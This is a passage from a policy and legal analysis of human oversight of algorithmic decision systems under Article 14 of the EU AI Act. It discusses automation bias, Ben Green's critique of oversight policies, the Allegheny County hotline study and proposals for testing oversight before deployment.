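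The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For the recruiter, that would mean learning which kinds of CV the software misjudges and how often, which is more useful than a general warning not to trust it too much.

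### The duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see three difficulties with it.

The explicit duty falls on the provider, but many causes of automation bias lie with the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the employer decides how many files the recruiter must review, what training she gets and whether she answers for the results. A provider might therefore assume that adding a warning is enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes, because Article 26(2) requires them to give overseers training and support. This reading is reasonable, but employers would have to infer a duty that the Act could have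 stated.

Automation bias is also hard to prove. If a recruiter approves one wrong rejection, she may have trusted the software too much, or read the file and made an ordinary mistake. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including time stamps. A log in which the recruiter approved 400 results in ten minutes would be strong evidence that she did not check them properly, but not of whether the cause was automation bias or rubber-stamping. Asking her would not resolve this either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

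Finally, people may disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the process fair, and with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Courts applying EU non-discrimination law look at the context rather than a fixed percentage. If the recruiter accepts the tool's selection, nobody can say that she over-relied on it without first deciding whether the selection was unfair. Likewise, nobody can calculate *c* and *f* for such decisions until the people involved agree on what counts as an error.

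Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt lawmakers would require anything so costly and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. The results for remedies are mixed, so a checklist could easily recommend measures that do not work in a particular workplace. Testing at least the most consequential systems seems worth the cost.

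Measures against automation bias can go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may encourage providers to make overseers doubt correct outputs, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in charge of decisions. When a system is accurate, however, even a little extra doubt can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a warning leads the recruiter to correct 60% of the software's errors instead of 50%. If the software is wrong about 10% of applicants, the warning reduces total errors as long as the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides rises by less than about 1.1 percentage points. If the software is wrong about 1%, that share can rise by only about 0.1 points before total errors increase.

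## Ben Green's argument against oversight policies and the replies to it

People often miss a system's errors and sometimes add their own, so a law that relies on them to check the system may protect nobody. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that oversight policies around the world have this weakness, and that they also do harm by making bad systems look safe. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to a recruiter who reviews an algorithm's ranking of applicants, and much less to an auditor or the head of personnel who decides whether to buy the software.

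### The survey and the argument

Green collected 41 documents on government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American risk-assessment tool. He sorted them by the role they give to people:

- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known example, and countries such as Kenya and Brazil have passed similar laws.
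- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. All ten documents on the American tools are in this group.
- Seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green places the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act here, together with the 2019 Ethics Guidelines.

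None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Together, they call for a person who is free to overrule the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. The final Article 14 still fits this description.

Green's argument has five steps:

1. Oversight policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases and to make up for its inflexibility.
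2. The evidence shows that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore gives little protection.
4. It still makes flawed systems seem acceptable, and it moves the blame for harm from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore make institutional oversight their main safeguard. Under this arrangement, an agency must justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

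Green explicitly rejects the idea that governments should simply remove people and let algorithms run alone. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, nevertheless cites him as someone who would abandon human review altogether.

### Other purposes of oversight

Human oversight may have purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects it with fairness in three ways. Oversight can reduce discrimination, it ensures that somebody can be held legally responsible, since an AI system cannot be liable, and it brings empathy into the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that he looks after his siblings, and extends his deadlines. Similarly, a rejected job applicant can explain a gap in her CV to a recruiter and ask for reasons. She may value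 that even if the recruiter makes as many mistakes as the software.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but the evidence about errors still weakens it somewhat. The teacher helps only because she considers more than the mark, and an applicant gains little from a hearing with someone who then defers to the score. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk than to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

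The objection is also a better argument for a right to a hearing than for Article 14, which aims to reduce risks. As Corrêa and colleagues point out, the Act does not name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight. An overseer who treats applicants kindly but misses discriminatory rankings does not achieve Article 14's aim.

### Judges, police officers and child welfare staff

Green's evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, and it includes cases of people trusting an algorithm too much and of people wrongly overriding one. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Walter cites a study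 by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that if judges had followed the algorithm, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss to public safety.

An override is not necessarily an error, because pretrial scores leave out some factors that judges must consider. Those factors might justify some of the extra detentions, but they are a much weaker justification for the racial disparity.

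In the studies that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, though many policymakers hope that explanations will help people decide when to override. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong predictions, and making a model's workings transparent reduced people's ability to detect its errors. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation helped more participants recognise that an algorithm was biased, yet their decisions were no better on average. People seem able to recognise bad advice without knowing what to do instead.

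The best evidence against Green comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault then caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data, often with zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

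Staff noticed many of the underestimates. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff did less well with overestimates. The highest scores flagged a call for "mandatory" investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged in error, so they were more sceptical of the false flags but still followed most of them.

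De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that staff could see the underlying records, had time to read them, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. They also note that the study is retrospective and that many of the errors were mild. The "wrong" scores in the study were ones the tool had calculated from wrong data, so the study shows that staff can catch faulty data but provides less evidence about whether they would notice that the model itself was badly designed.

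Green mentions the Allegheny study in half a sentence and contrasts it with other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The study deserves more weight, because it concerns real decisions and suggests when checking works. Later research, including the Joint Research Centre's experiment, mostly supports his doubts, but the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues qualifies them, because it found gains where the AI did not outperform people. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an agency cannot assume its staff will manage to oversee algorithms, but not the broader claim that people cannot do so.

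### Better design and the "ironies of automation"

Perhaps overseers fail because organisations give them an unclear screen, little training and no authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object that managers routinely ignore.
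- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, and has no conflicting interest that stops her.

Compared with this list, Article 14 has some gaps. It covers the power to override and the ability to understand outputs, but contains little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both invite only the best candidates and prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite someone who looks less suitable, her two roles conflict. They also warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. Faas and colleagues suggest that more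 satisfying work could strengthen the right intentions, though it would not stop someone who meant harm.

Sterz and colleagues also observe that Article 14(4) mentions the system's outputs but not its inputs. This omission matters in cases like Allegheny County, where the inputs were wrong and staff had access to the correct records.

The definition leaves the empirical problem unsolved. To find out whether a recruiter knows "enough", an employer has to check whether she catches errors, and Green doubts that she will.

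Institutions can also plan for overseers who lack skill or have bad incentives. Democratic theorists call this institutionalised distrust. Citizens can trust a democracy partly because elections, courts and limited terms of office do not depend on officials being good. Applied to AI, this could mean asking for proof that overseers are competent, rotating outside auditors, having several people decide together, and letting those affected appeal. These measures can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a developer to win them over, but also replaces them just as they gain experience.

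In response to hopes that better design will improve oversight, Green cites the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to supervise the machine. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, and automation can also erode the skills that supervision needs. Green adds that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the point about skills to the AI Act, and argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work that AI now does for them.

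Bainbridge's argument is most convincing where the person and the system do the same task with the same information, as when a recruiter rereads CVs that the software has already scored. It is less convincing where the person has information the system lacks. The Allegheny staff had the call itself and the correct records, so they could catch errors without being better than the tool at prediction. Their advantage may not last, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join after the tool's introduction, and never learn to work without it, would do as well.

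The case for better design therefore holds only for particular workplaces where someone has tested it. Green accepts that how far oversight can improve is an open question, and he considers some methods promising, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But the possibility that oversight could work well does not justify basing a law on the assumption that it will.

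### False assurance and misplaced blame

Green's main example of false assurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The Court allowed judges to use it as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

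Green finds this contradictory, because courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, but if scores do change sentences, the Court's concerns about accuracy and due process still apply. He slightly overstates the dilemma, since a score could lead a judge to reread a file without determining the sentence. But he is right that the Court relied on judges to correct the tool's errors without good evidence that they do.

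A Detroit case illustrates how blame can shift. Police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green does not excuse the officers entirely, but he holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible because they chose to introduce an unreliable system, of a kind that is less accurate on Black faces, in a city with a large Black population.

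Sterz and colleagues help explain why such blame can be unfair. They argue that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, so an organisation that withholds any of these cannot pass the responsibility to its overseer. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers feel this too. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. Corrêa and colleagues fear that the AI Act could put a disproportionate burden on the appointed overseer, whom they call the weakest link in the chain.

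Green's criticism applies only partly to the AI Act, because the Act does not rely on Article 14 alone. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data, achieve adequate accuracy, keep logs and monitor the system after sale. Adding a human reviewer does not release a company from these duties, which addresses much of Green's complaint about loopholes. His complaint about missing evidence still applies, because the Act does not clearly require proof that oversight works.

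Green also argues that better oversight could make matters worse if a system is unjust even when it is accurate. He considers police facial recognition unjust in this way, and expects good quality control to make such systems harder to oppose. Readers who would accept police facial recognition under strict limits will not find this persuasive, because they disagree with him about the technology itself.

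Critics made similar complaints about nominal review in 2026. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that a since-withdrawn EU proposal on AI liability excluded systems if a person played a role in them, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human review in American public agencies could become "procedural theater" if officials have neither the time nor the incentive to question what they approve.

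### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are unacceptable however well the system works. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how far rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
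|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mainly or alone | People decide mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

The agency also needs evidence that people and the algorithm can work together, if it plans to have them do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

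In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and needs approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval, after a public discussion, before using surveillance technology. This is a form of what the Ethics Guidelines call human-in-command, in which the public has a share in the decision.

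Green's proposal could be expensive and slow. A small town that wanted to rank applicants for its own vacancies would have to fund the experiments, write the report and wait for a vote. If its current hiring is more biased than the software, the delay also does harm. Laypeople in an experiment may behave differently from experienced staff. A council can also approve a system that harms an unpopular minority, and Green admits that good public participation is still an open challenge. Private employers have no electorate, so the second stage is hard to apply to most recruitment.

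The AI Act resembles the first stage of Green's proposal more than the second. Green found that the 2021 draft of the Act already required assessments of trustworthiness. But it had few absolute bans, did not account for how much discretion a decision needs, and did not require public approval or prior tests of people working with the system. The final Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess how most Annex III systems affect fundamental rights before first using them, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. However, describing oversight does not show that it works, and the Act does not require public bodies to get public approval.

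### Tests before deployment

Lawmakers could adopt the testing without the public vote. Walter proposes adding a test of human oversight to the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The simplest test would compare the results with an overseer to those of the system alone. He also wants the tests to try giving overseers feedback on their past decisions. In the experiment by Biermann and colleagues, feedback improved participants' decisions and their ability to recognise bias, though Walter expects it to work best where the task and the algorithm stay the same.

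*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for randomised controlled trials. It cites the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, when a self-driving car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. By then the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop paying attention.

The two proposals differ on what should happen after a failed test. Walter proposes that the law limit or prohibit human oversight where it does not prevent harm or makes decisions worse. The opinion piece proposes keeping a system out of use in its current form if it shows biases that overseers cannot prevent. Walter's remedy makes sense only if the system is good enough to run alone, because removing the overseer from a flawed system leaves its errors in place and takes away a safeguard for the people affected.

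A single test before launch could also give too favourable a result. Spatola reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

Providers cannot do all of this testing, because they do not control their customers' workplaces. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, doubts that Article 14 will succeed in organisations such as police departments, where conditions may differ greatly from those in a provider's laboratory. Corrêa and colleagues argue that deployers, who are free to organise oversight as they like, are therefore obliged to identify and test the overseer's tasks, although the Act does not say so expressly.
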